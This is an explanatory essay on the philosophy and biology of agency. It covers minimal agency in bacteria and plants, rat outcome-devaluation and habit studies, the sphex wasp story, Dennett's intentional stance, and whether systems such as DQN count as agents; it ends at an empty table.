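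Barandiaran and colleagues have a reason to prefer the second kind, because they think an agent as a whole has to regulate its interactions. A subsystem that follows a fixed rule, whatever state the rest of the system is in, is more like an outside constraint on the system. A cell that swims towards a sugar it cannot digest is following a rule that evolution installed, much as a thermostat follows a rule that an engineer installed. But if this requirement rules out ordinary chemotaxis, then *E. coli* is not acting during most of its swimming, which is awkward for a theory that takes bacteria as its model. Their formal definition is less strict. It requires only that the change in the interaction help maintain some of the processes that make up the system, and swimming towards aspartate usually does. The paper leaves open how to treat reflexes, which raise the same problem.

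The philosopher of biology Alvaro Moreno has a model of minimal agency that fits ordinary chemotaxis better, summarised by Militello (2019) in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*. In this model, a minimal agent has a metabolism that keeps producing the agent and a regulatory subsystem that controls how the agent changes its surroundings. The subsystem is "dynamically decoupled", which means roughly that the metabolism builds and powers it but does not control its moment-to-moment operation. The receptors, tags and motors of *E. coli* seem to be such a subsystem. They sometimes lead the cell to a useless sugar, but they exist only because the cell keeps making them, which it can do only if they usually lead it to food.

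Decoupling is probably a matter of degree. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argued that in the most basic organisms, sensing and moving are metabolic processes, so we can separate an organism's self-construction from its activity in the environment only in thought. The two become easier to tell apart as organisms get larger. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), also distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest that could exist. He argues that even someone trying to build the latter in a laboratory has to learn from how living things became agents.

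### Whole organisms and learners

In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), Tyler Burge starts from examples that seem obviously active, such as swimming, eating and mating, and looks for what they share, instead of making self-maintenance the test. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, quotes Burge's answer from a book that repeats much of the paper. An action is useful, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, and it must come from what Burge calls "central behavioral capacities", not from subsystems alone. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, acts when it turns its gullet towards food and eats, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. Burge counts shivering and sneezing as passive because central capacities do not normally produce them, even though they are useful behaviours of the whole animal.

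The meaning of "central" is fairly clear in animals with a central nervous system, but Pollon argues that it is not clear at all in a paramecium. The nucleus is the obvious counterpart of the brain, but it influences nearly everything in the cell by controlling which genes are active, so protein transport would count as an action too. If Burge instead just relies on the examples, Pollon objects, the theory becomes trivial, because no biological discovery could count against it. Burge might do better to point to the electrical signals that coordinate the beating of the paramecium's cilia, the tiny hairs with which it swims. These signals steer the whole cell but do not control its protein transport. Someone would still have to find an equivalent for each kind of organism, and bacteria don't even have a nucleus.

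Pollon proposes a test that is easier to apply. It defines basic agency as moving to the best overall place in one's environment, given several features that may favor different places. The evidence comes from simple organisms such as the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*. *E. coli* seems to pass as well, since it has several kinds of receptors that feed into the same signal to its motors. A thermostat fails the test because it doesn't move around its environment.

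Fred Dretske sets a much stricter standard for action. In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999) and earlier work, he argued that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this requires learning. As Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, an internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour when in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. Suppose a bird pecks at things and discovers that red pellets taste good. A state of its visual system that occurs when red pellets are present comes to trigger pecking, because that state indicates red pellets. Dretske says that the bird now thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and that this thought governs what it does.

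The thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer made the connection. In the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, evolution made it. *E. coli* seems to belong with them, because its chemical tags adjust its sensitivity but don't enable it to learn new responses. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should be able to establish the connection when evolution or design cannot. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, plants and simple artefacts would count as agents, but admits that this is unsatisfying. The requirement is also hard to accept for some animals. A newly hatched turtle that crawls down the beach to the sea has had no chance to learn that this is a good idea, but it would be strange to deny that it is doing something.

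At the other extreme, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency. Moreno uses the term only for the processes by which an organism deals with its environment, and not for those that make the organism what it is. Rosslenbroich and colleagues reject this restriction. For them, a cell is already active when it keeps its membrane at the right fluidity by adding more unsaturated fats when the membrane stiffens and more saturated fats when it loosens. They also cite an estimate that the cells of a resting person turn over about 1.7 kilograms of ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, every hour. An organism has to do this work continuously to avoid decay, and they see foraging or flight as a further development of the same activity.

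### Plants

These accounts diverge most on plants. Rosslenbroich and colleagues describe growth itself as agency, since shoots push up against gravity and roots force their way through soil. Burge holds that plants do not behave at all, and so cannot act, though Pollon points out that biologists do not generally share this view of plant behaviour. Dretske counts what a plant does as action only if the plant has learned it. A seedling that bends towards a window should qualify as an agent under the three conditions set by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, because it builds and maintains its own body, changes how much light reaches its leaves, and needs the light to survive. The bending takes hours instead of seconds, but the conditions set no minimum speed.

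Philosophers argue more often about whether plants think or perceive. In *Are Plants Cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that plants are literally cognitive agents, citing evidence of anticipation, learning and memory. They are replying to Fred Adams, who holds that plants and bacteria respond only to the here and now, in an inflexible, hardwired way. *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* takes the middle position that plants sense light and gravity but have no use for perception, which it defines as sensing something as distinct from oneself. Making that distinction matters to a creature that can approach things or drop them.

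Minimal agency requires some purpose but neither thought nor perception, so a plant that cannot think or perceive could still be a minimal agent. *Perceiving Plants* compares a plant with a puddle and a water wheel. A puddle evaporates when it gets hot, but has no goal. The wheel's goal is to power a mill, but unlike a plant, it does not aim to maintain itself. If that aim is what makes the plant an agent, the same test should exclude every other machine that gets its purpose from us.

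### The argument against machine agency

One can put the argument in three steps:

1. An agent acts according to norms of its own.
2. A system's norms are its own only if they arise from what it has to do to keep itself going.
3. No present machine keeps itself going in the required way.

It follows that no present machine is an agent. A chess program can lose every game, and an AI agent can book the wrong flight, without endangering their own existence. People supply their goals, hardware and electricity. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020), in *Pregnant Agencies*, call a system "heteronomous" if its norms come from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that AI researchers should not treat a system that only optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, similarly requires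 an agent to have a self-producing organisation and a built-in goal, and so far only organisms have shown both.

The argument does not rule out machine agents. As Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, the three conditions do not include being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that patterns of brain activity or habits might sustain themselves much as a metabolism does, and that robots could be a good way to study this.

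Functionalists, who care about how a system works rather than what it is made of, usually reject the second step. They agree that an agent needs standards by which it can succeed or fail, but think a history of learning or selection can provide them. Butlin develops this idea by comparing two neural networks. The first, AlexNet, learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with the correct ones. It meets Dretske's conditions because it learned to produce the label "panda" in response to an internal pattern correlated with pandas. But its answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, so Butlin does not think it pursues a goal.

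DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, is different. It estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, which is the total reward that it can expect to follow, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that a move scores nothing, so *R* = 0, but leads to a position that the system values at 10. If γ is 0.9 and the move's current value is 0, the error is 9, and the system becomes more likely to make that move again. It comes to choose moves because of what they lead to. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and argues that it makes systems trained by reinforcement learning minimal agents, while AlexNet is not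 one.

A defender of the argument can answer that DQN's programmers chose its reward, the game score. They did, but it is not obvious why that should matter. Natural selection gave salmon the drive to swim upriver and spawn, and many die soon afterwards. They certainly seem to be acting, though hardly to keep themselves alive. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher allow for such cases, since they hold that complex organisms develop further norms, including social and linguistic ones, which can conflict with the needs of the metabolism. But if an agent's norms can come to oppose its survival, it is harder to insist that they must have begun with survival. The second step looks like the weakest part of the argument, because self-maintenance may well explain why things can go well or badly for a bacterium and not for a thermostat without settling whether either of them acts.

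The historical account has an awkward consequence too. Suppose molecules in a pond happened to form an exact copy of a living *E. coli*. It would swim, tumble and feed like any other, but a strictly historical account implies that it has no goals, because it has no history of learning or selection. On Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account, it would be an agent from the start.

### Is "agency" just another word for life?

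If a theory counts every living thing as an agent and no machine as one, it may just be using "agency" as a new name for being alive. The match alone would not prove this, because two terms can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning. Animals with hearts also have kidneys, but "has a heart" doesn't mean "has kidneys". Whether agency differs from life in this way depends on whether the theory describes it well enough for us to recognise it without already knowing what is alive.

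Rosslenbroich and colleagues have the most trouble with this question. They define agency as the overall autonomous activity of the organism to maintain its life functions and operate in its environment, so by definition only organisms have it. They distinguish several levels of agency, the highest of which involves following preconceived goals. But if making ATP is already agency, then a sleeper is exercising agency the whole time, even when his arm goes up because somebody tickles it. We would still need another word for raising an arm on purpose, which the sleeper is not doing.

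The three conditions of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde keep that contrast. The kitten and the person with a tremor are both alive, but neither is acting in the interaction described. It is less clear which systems could ever qualify as agents. A program that controls the cooling fan of the computer it runs on seems to meet the letter of the formal definition. The fan would stop without the program, and the program would stop without the fan because the processor would overheat. The program also adjusts the airflow in a way that keeps both going. If it does meet the definition, the fan controller is an agent and the third step of the argument against machines is false. One could exclude it by requiring an agent to produce its own material parts, as Moreno's metabolic model does. But then no machine could qualify without something very like a metabolism, and nobody disputed that a chess program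 lacks one.

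## How can an animal that pursues a goal be told from one that only reacts?

Watching a rat press a lever for food does not show whether it is pursuing the food or only reacting to the lever. Each time food followed a press, the reward may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, until the sight alone was enough to trigger a press. Such a rat could press just as often as one that knows what the lever does and wants the food.

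In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for telling an animal that pursues a goal from one that only reacts. An animal meets the belief criterion if it acts as it does because it has learned what the action causes. It meets the desire criterion if it acts because it wants that result now. A rat that meets both presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings food, which is a laboratory version of Davidson's primary reason. Experimenters can test for belief by changing what the action causes, and for desire by changing how much the animal wants the result, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. A causal definition of agents in computer science uses the same logic.

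People readily see purposes even in sunflowers that turn towards the light. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, use this example to argue that claims about animal beliefs and desires will be credible only once somebody can say when they would be wrong. Watching animals in their natural surroundings does not help much, because they have evolved to suit those surroundings, and a fixed reaction and a reasoned choice often produce the same movement there. Experimenters have to create unusual situations in which the two would produce different movements.

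### Spoiling the reward

The standard test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Experimenters make a reward unattractive and check whether the animal stops working for it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the original experiment. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat pellets and made those rats ill with an injection of lithium chloride. A second group had both the pellets and the illness, but at separate times. After several rounds, the first group was eating fewer pellets than the second. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than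 the others.

The rats had become ill after eating the pellets, not after pressing the lever, so the illness should not have weakened any link between seeing the lever and pressing it. A rat that only reacted to the lever should have pressed as much as before. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

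This reasoning works only if no pellets arrive during the test. If they did, even a rat that only reacts could press, taste a pellet, and become less inclined to press again, because the bad taste would weaken the link directly. Without pellets, the rats have to rely on what they learned beforehand. All the rats press less when the lever produces nothing, so the evidence is the difference between the groups, not the overall decline in pressing.

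Balleine and colleagues' own experiment shows that a rewarded test can mislead. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever or the reverse, to get a drink. In one half-hour session the drink was sugar water. Straight after it, eight rats got an injection that made them ill. The other eight got the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. During the session, the two groups had performed the second action at similar rates, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. In the next day's test without reward, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. When the experimenters later brought back the sugar water, these rats soon performed both actions less. Someone who saw only the rewarded test would have wrongly concluded that the first action had depended all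 along on how much the rats wanted sugar.

A rat with a new dislike of sugar still performs the first action towards getting some, and a second experiment suggests that this is because it has not yet discovered its dislike. This time all the rats fell ill straight after the session. Before the test, half of them tasted sugar water again, while the other half had plain water. The rats that had tasted the sugar performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues call it incentive learning when an animal discovers a food's new value by tasting it again.

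The second action, the one closest to the reward, declined without any new taste of sugar. The paper attributes this to a Pavlovian process: roughly, things associated with a reward become less attractive when the reward does. Such a decline may not require a belief about what the action causes, so actions further from the reward provide better evidence of that belief.

Heyes and Dickinson point out that a rat may be pursuing sugar water even if going from hungry to thirsty doesn't change how hard it works for it. Rats do adjust to this switch, but only if they have previously had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. If a rat's effort doesn't change, the experimenter may have failed to change what the rat wants.

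### How practice makes a habit

In 1982, Adams found that practice could abolish the effect of devaluation. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses before the food became unpleasant pressed less in the test, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed, in the strict sense that it meets both criteria, and the second a habit. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual theory, in which two brain systems compete for control. One evaluates what an action will bring, while the other gradually links a situation to a response. Repetition shifts the balance towards the second. Studies of rats support the theory, since damage to different parts of the brain disrupts different systems.

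Dickinson argued in 1985 that practice produces habits indirectly, by making a rat press at a steady rate, so that it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. If so, even a short period of training should produce habits when the rate of pressing makes little difference to the rate of reward, and it does. For example, if food becomes available about once a minute and the next press delivers it, a rat that presses twice as fast gets hardly any more food. If every tenth press delivers food instead, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much, and has a much better chance to learn what its presses do.

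The same rat can therefore pursue a goal at one stage of training and follow a habit at another, with no visible change in how it presses the lever. Pressing out of habit is still something the rat does, because it guides its paw to the lever, which is all that Frankfurt's account of action requires. Similarly, a driver who sets out for the shops on a Saturday but turns towards the office out of habit is still guiding the car.

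In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported producing habits in a laboratory study of 31 volunteers. The volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, for one day or for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Afterwards, those with one day of practice pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through practice, and failed every time. Two of the attempts used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students used foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks. A square on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which they could prevent with the left pedal, and the right side worked the same way. One group had 6 practice trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist, told the students about it, and ran nine trials without any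 shocks. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep protecting the disconnected wrist.

Two more teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but they interpreted the failure differently. Most of their volunteers kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day of practice, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further practice adds little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of practice again produced no more habits than one, but this time most students stopped responding for the devalued outcome. Those who carried on had often misunderstood the instructions.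 Similarly, in the two earlier data sets, apparent habits were more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well.

This looks like the better explanation. If one day of practice did create a habit, three days should create at least a stronger one. The dispute also involves the same problem as the experiments on thirsty rats. Someone who keeps working for a reward may be acting out of habit or may still want the reward.

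Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile phone game in which longer training produced more habits, although the most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, from 2025, reports inflexible responses after a session of about an hour. The study had to exclude about half the participants from the first version of its task and about 30% from a later one, and it has yet to show that the task captures habits in everyday life. In other experiments, people reverted to practised responses when they had to react very quickly, but corrected them when they had more time. People probably form habits much as rats do, but override them when they have time to think.

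### Chicks that had to walk away from food

Outcome devaluation changes what an animal wants. To test the belief criterion, an experimenter has to change what its action causes. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, did this with 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway with a food cup. Whenever a chick moved, a machine moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could still catch up with it. For the other half it moved twice as far. If the cup starts at a distance *d* in front of such a chick, and the chick moves a distance *x*, they meet when

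*x* = *d* + 2*x*, so *x* = −*d*.

The minus sign means that the chick has to walk away from the cup to reach it. If the cup is 30 centimetres ahead, the chick must retreat 30 centimetres while the cup moves 60 centimetres towards it.

Each chick had a hundred trials over ten days, with a minute to reach the food in each. When only the cup moved, the chicks that could walk towards it succeeded on 99% of trials, and those that had to walk away from it succeeded on 35%. When everything the chick could see moved with the cup, the figures were 94% and 22%. Many of the unsuccessful chicks repeatedly chased the cup down the runway. With the machine switched off, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks didn't fail because they were too weak or too full.

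If a chick approaches food because it has learned that approaching gets it food, it should stop when approaching drives the food away. Heyes and Dickinson therefore regard a chick's failure to stop as evidence that its approach does not rest on a belief about the effects of approaching. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that getting the food on about 30% of trials might be enough to sustain the belief.

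Heyes and Dickinson answered with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food, and pecked at the light. The experimenters then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. With no food following the light, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon resumed pecking, which cancelled the food once more. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting food by not pecking revived the pecking each time, though it would hardly confirm a belief that pecking brought food.

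The reply works well for the pigeon, but the chicks are a more complicated case. When only the cup moved, every chick that had to walk away from the food got better at first and then worse. They learned to head for a strip of glittery tape that marked where they and the cup would meet, but later they began to turn round too early and lunge at the cup, which shot away from them. Hershberger thinks they were torn between going to the tape and to the food.

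One chick did much better even though all its surroundings moved. Chick No. 3 missed only 6 of its last 60 trials. It held its head high and stepped sideways until the tape was directly in front of it, then lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup like the others, but it soon gave up and returned to sidestepping. Hershberger describes a fixed pattern of movement that worked as long as the chick ignored the cup, so the chick may not have learned what its steps achieved. Showing whether it moved this way to get the food would have required a devaluation test.

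Hershberger thinks the other chicks did have a goal, which was to see the cup grow larger. In his view, a chick's legs automatically do whatever normally reduces the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see, so it can choose what to approach but not how to approach it. On this interpretation, the chicks failed because they couldn't change their method. Even if he is right, they fail the belief criterion, and whether they count as pursuing a goal depends on whether controlling what one sees is enough. The failure is also weak evidence about older birds, since these chicks had spent nearly all their lives in small, dark cages.

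Some philosophers set a lower standard for animal belief. Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs* reports four criteria that Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen proposed in 2020. The first is that an animal uses information about the world flexibly. Starzak and Newen find evidence of belief in rats, chimpanzees and dogs.

### The wasp that starts over

The sphex wasp that goes back into her burrow to check it whenever someone moves her prey is probably the most famous example of behaviour that looks intelligent but isn't. Most philosophers and cognitive scientists know the story from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, in which the prey is a cricket and the wasp checks the burrow forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine. Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years, partly to describe the fear that people might be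 sphexish too, only less obviously.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre saw one wasp repeat the check forty times. But when he tested a second colony of the same species, the first wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and her neighbours soon did the same. Wooldridge's probable source was an encyclopaedic work by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. He left out a more flexible American wasp that it mentions in the same paragraph as the famous one.

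| Observer | Wasp | Repeats before she took the prey straight in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, first colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | Still repeating after 40 |
| Fabre, second colony | *Sphex flavipennis* | 2 or 3 for the first wasp |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham | *Sphex ichneumonea* | 4 to 7 |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 |
| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | 3 or 4 at most |

Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. So the endless loop does happen, but it isn't typical of digger wasps.

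Even a wasp that never breaks out of the loop may not be making a mistake. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps turn round inside the burrow and cannot pull in their prey without doing so. Brockmann thought that the routine keeps prey from getting stuck in the entrance. These are good evolutionary reasons for the routine, but they may not be the wasp's own reasons. As Heyes and Dickinson argue, a behaviour can be well adapted even if the animal has no idea what it achieves. The cricket test doesn't change how much the wasp wants the prey inside or whether dragging the prey gets it there, so it can't show whether the wasp meets Heyes and Dickinson's criteria.

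Other observations come closer to showing pursuit of a goal. One of Teschner's wasps, nesting on a steep slope, lost her caterpillar six times because it slid away while she turned round. The seventh time, she held it above the entrance and braked it with her legs as she turned. The ethologist Gerard Baerends gave wasps artificial plaster nests so that he could change what was inside. A wasp inspected her nest, then adjusted how many caterpillars she brought according to how far the larva had grown and how much food was left. The effect lasted into the next day, and she could remember the state of several nests at once. An inherited rule, such as "bring more when the store is low", might still explain this. Even so, she responds to much more than the wasp in the story, who seems to notice nothing.

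### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello starts from feedback control, by which some organisms pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor how well they are doing. He distinguishes four kinds of agency, which he thinks appeared one after another among the ancestors of human beings. emptywheel's *free will agency and evolution* (2023) lists the living animals he uses to represent them, and Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains* summarises what each kind adds.

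| Kind of agency | First appeared in | Living example | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Setting goals instead of merely reacting |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | Changing strategy in pursuit of a goal |
| Rational | Early apes | Great apes | Predicting what others will do from one's own tendencies |
| Socially normative, or shared | Early humans | People | Working with others towards a joint goal |

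A lizard that stalks an insect and stops when it escapes would fit the first description, and a squirrel that starts along one branch, stops, and tries another would fit the second. The evidence on apes includes experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant rival could not see. The evidence on people includes three-year-olds who protest when a puppet plays a game by the wrong rules.

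Tomasello later applied a similar sequence to children. According to Duke University's *Agency and Cognitive Development*, he holds that babies are goal-directed agents from birth and learn about what is actually there. At 9 to 12 months they become intentional agents, who can also imagine possibilities. At 3 to 4 years they begin to think about their own thinking and to understand shared norms.

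The lowest boundary, between animals with no agency and those with the simplest kind, is the hardest to defend. Tomasello's example of an animal with no agency is the tiny worm *C. elegans*. Feedback control cannot distinguish the worm from a lizard, because even a thermostat has it. The difference has to be deciding and monitoring, which are much harder to observe. Hershberger's chicks are vertebrates, like lizards, yet many of the 20 that had to walk away from their food to get it were still chasing it down the runway after ten days.

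The sequence also follows only the line of descent that leads to people. Insects, octopuses and crows are on other branches, so a wasp that keeps track of several nests has no obvious place in it. An animal also doesn't always act at the level assigned to its species. Rats, as mammals, count as intentional agents in this scheme, but after 500 rewarded lever presses a rat will keep pressing for food it no longer wants.

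## Is agency a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

People can often predict what a rat will do next by asking what it wants and believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. If he is right, the standard view's requirement that agents have beliefs and desires is much easier to meet than it seems, and whether something is an agent depends at least partly on how well describing it in those terms predicts its behavior.

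### Three ways to predict what something will do

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does a simple version of this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. If someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, this method fails and one has to return to the physical stance.

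Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to notice, and what it ought to want. They then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. For example, they might predict that a chess program will leave a knight alone because it knows it would lose a rook by taking the knight, and it wants to keep the rook.

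Most people would accept the intentional stance as a useful trick, but Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in abundance really does have beliefs and desires. He accepts that the strategy works on clams, which it describes as keeping their grip until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and even a little on lightning. An electrician once explained to him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, so one can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning.

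An obvious objection is that the strategy works on everything, even the lectern in front of Dennett as he gave his lecture. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that this prediction gives us nothing new. We already know that a lectern or a rock will do nothing, and we make up the beliefs and desires to fit.

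A harder objection to this reply is that perhaps we need the intentional stance for rats and people only because we are not clever enough to manage without it. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who understand us as completely as an engineer understands a thermostat. They can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street without having to think of anybody as wanting anything. Dennett answers that when a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials, but countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Without the idea of an order, the Martians can't see what these movements have in common. Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

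### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what kind of fact this is. He proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. Take a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, it takes fewer bits to send "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions. As the number of stray dots grows, so does the list, until this description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot one.

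He then moves to a case closer to agency, the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. In principle, one could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. On one estimate, it would need about 10^13 cells, and a screen showing them all would be about three kilometres across. Someone who knew only the rule could predict everything the grid would do, but would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks to get to the next move. Someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could work out the likely move in their head. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break it, but they would need far less calculation.

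This is a good answer to the objection that anything can be called an agent. Attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern doesn't make it easier to describe. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in human affairs, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling these patterns and not by betting on them.

However, the test allows two different patterns to be real at once. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, but sometimes lead to different bets about what she will do. Each wins some of these bets and attributes the losses to noise, and both make money in the long run. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. This concession is limited, since both accounts have to keep predicting well, and he thinks such ties hardly matter in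 practice for anything as complicated as a person.

A simple system's states can usually be interpreted in more ways than a complex system's. We say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, but the same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing about the mechanism makes its states about temperature. Dennett imagines adding to the thermostat bit by bit. It gets an eye that recognises shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to find another job the device could do unchanged, and so harder to interpret its states in any other way. Dennett sees no single point at which it begins to have real beliefs.

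### Triangles that bully and circles that jump

People describe things as agents without first checking whether the description saves work. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The others all described the shapes as living things, mostly people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story, such as two men fighting over a girl.

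The tendency starts early. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, babies only a few days old turn towards simple shapes that move as if they were alive. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether one-year-olds also expect such shapes to act sensibly. The babies repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the babies looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, which suggests that the pointless jump surprised them. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, caution that a baby could expect the shortest available route to the goal without supposing that the circle believes or wants anything.

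The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film were pieces of cardboard that somebody moved a little between exposures. By Dennett's test, the students who saw them as agents had still found a real pattern. Heider and Simmel also wrote that the large triangle "chases" the others, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The pattern was real because the film-makers had put it there, but the students attributed it to the wrong system, since the cardboard would have done nothing by itself. The fact that something looks like an agent is therefore weak evidence that it is one, and a way of comparing descriptions that does not depend on anyone's impressions would help.

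### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives its response to each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. They then calculate how probable each kind of description makes a system's observed behavior.

The test system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is treated as a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on whether the cell ahead is empty or holds a wall or one of the balloons. That gives 24 possible situations, and about 10^14 rules that assign one move to each. The calculation averages over all these rules, and also over rules that only make some moves more likely than others. In effect, it estimates the rule from the triangle's moves. When the triangle is in a situation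 for the first time, each move has a probability of 1/4. If it goes left, the probability of left in that situation rises to 2/5, and if it goes left there again, to 1/2.

If we describe the triangle as an agent, it is trying to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, Orseau and colleagues work out the best moves from every square. They assume that the triangle makes one of these moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, then average over all values of ε and the four balloons.

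Let *M*_d be the probability that the mixture of devices gives to the observed moves, and *M*_g the probability that the mixture of agents gives to them. If both kinds of system are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

For a long series of moves, both probabilities are tiny, so it is easier to compare their negative natural logarithms, −ln *M*_d and −ln *M*_g, which are measured in nats. Each can be thought of as the length of a description of the moves. A move that was certain adds nothing to the length, and a move with a probability of 1/4 adds ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. Each nat of difference between the two lengths multiplies the odds in favor of the shorter description by *e*, or about 2.7.

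| What the triangle does | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
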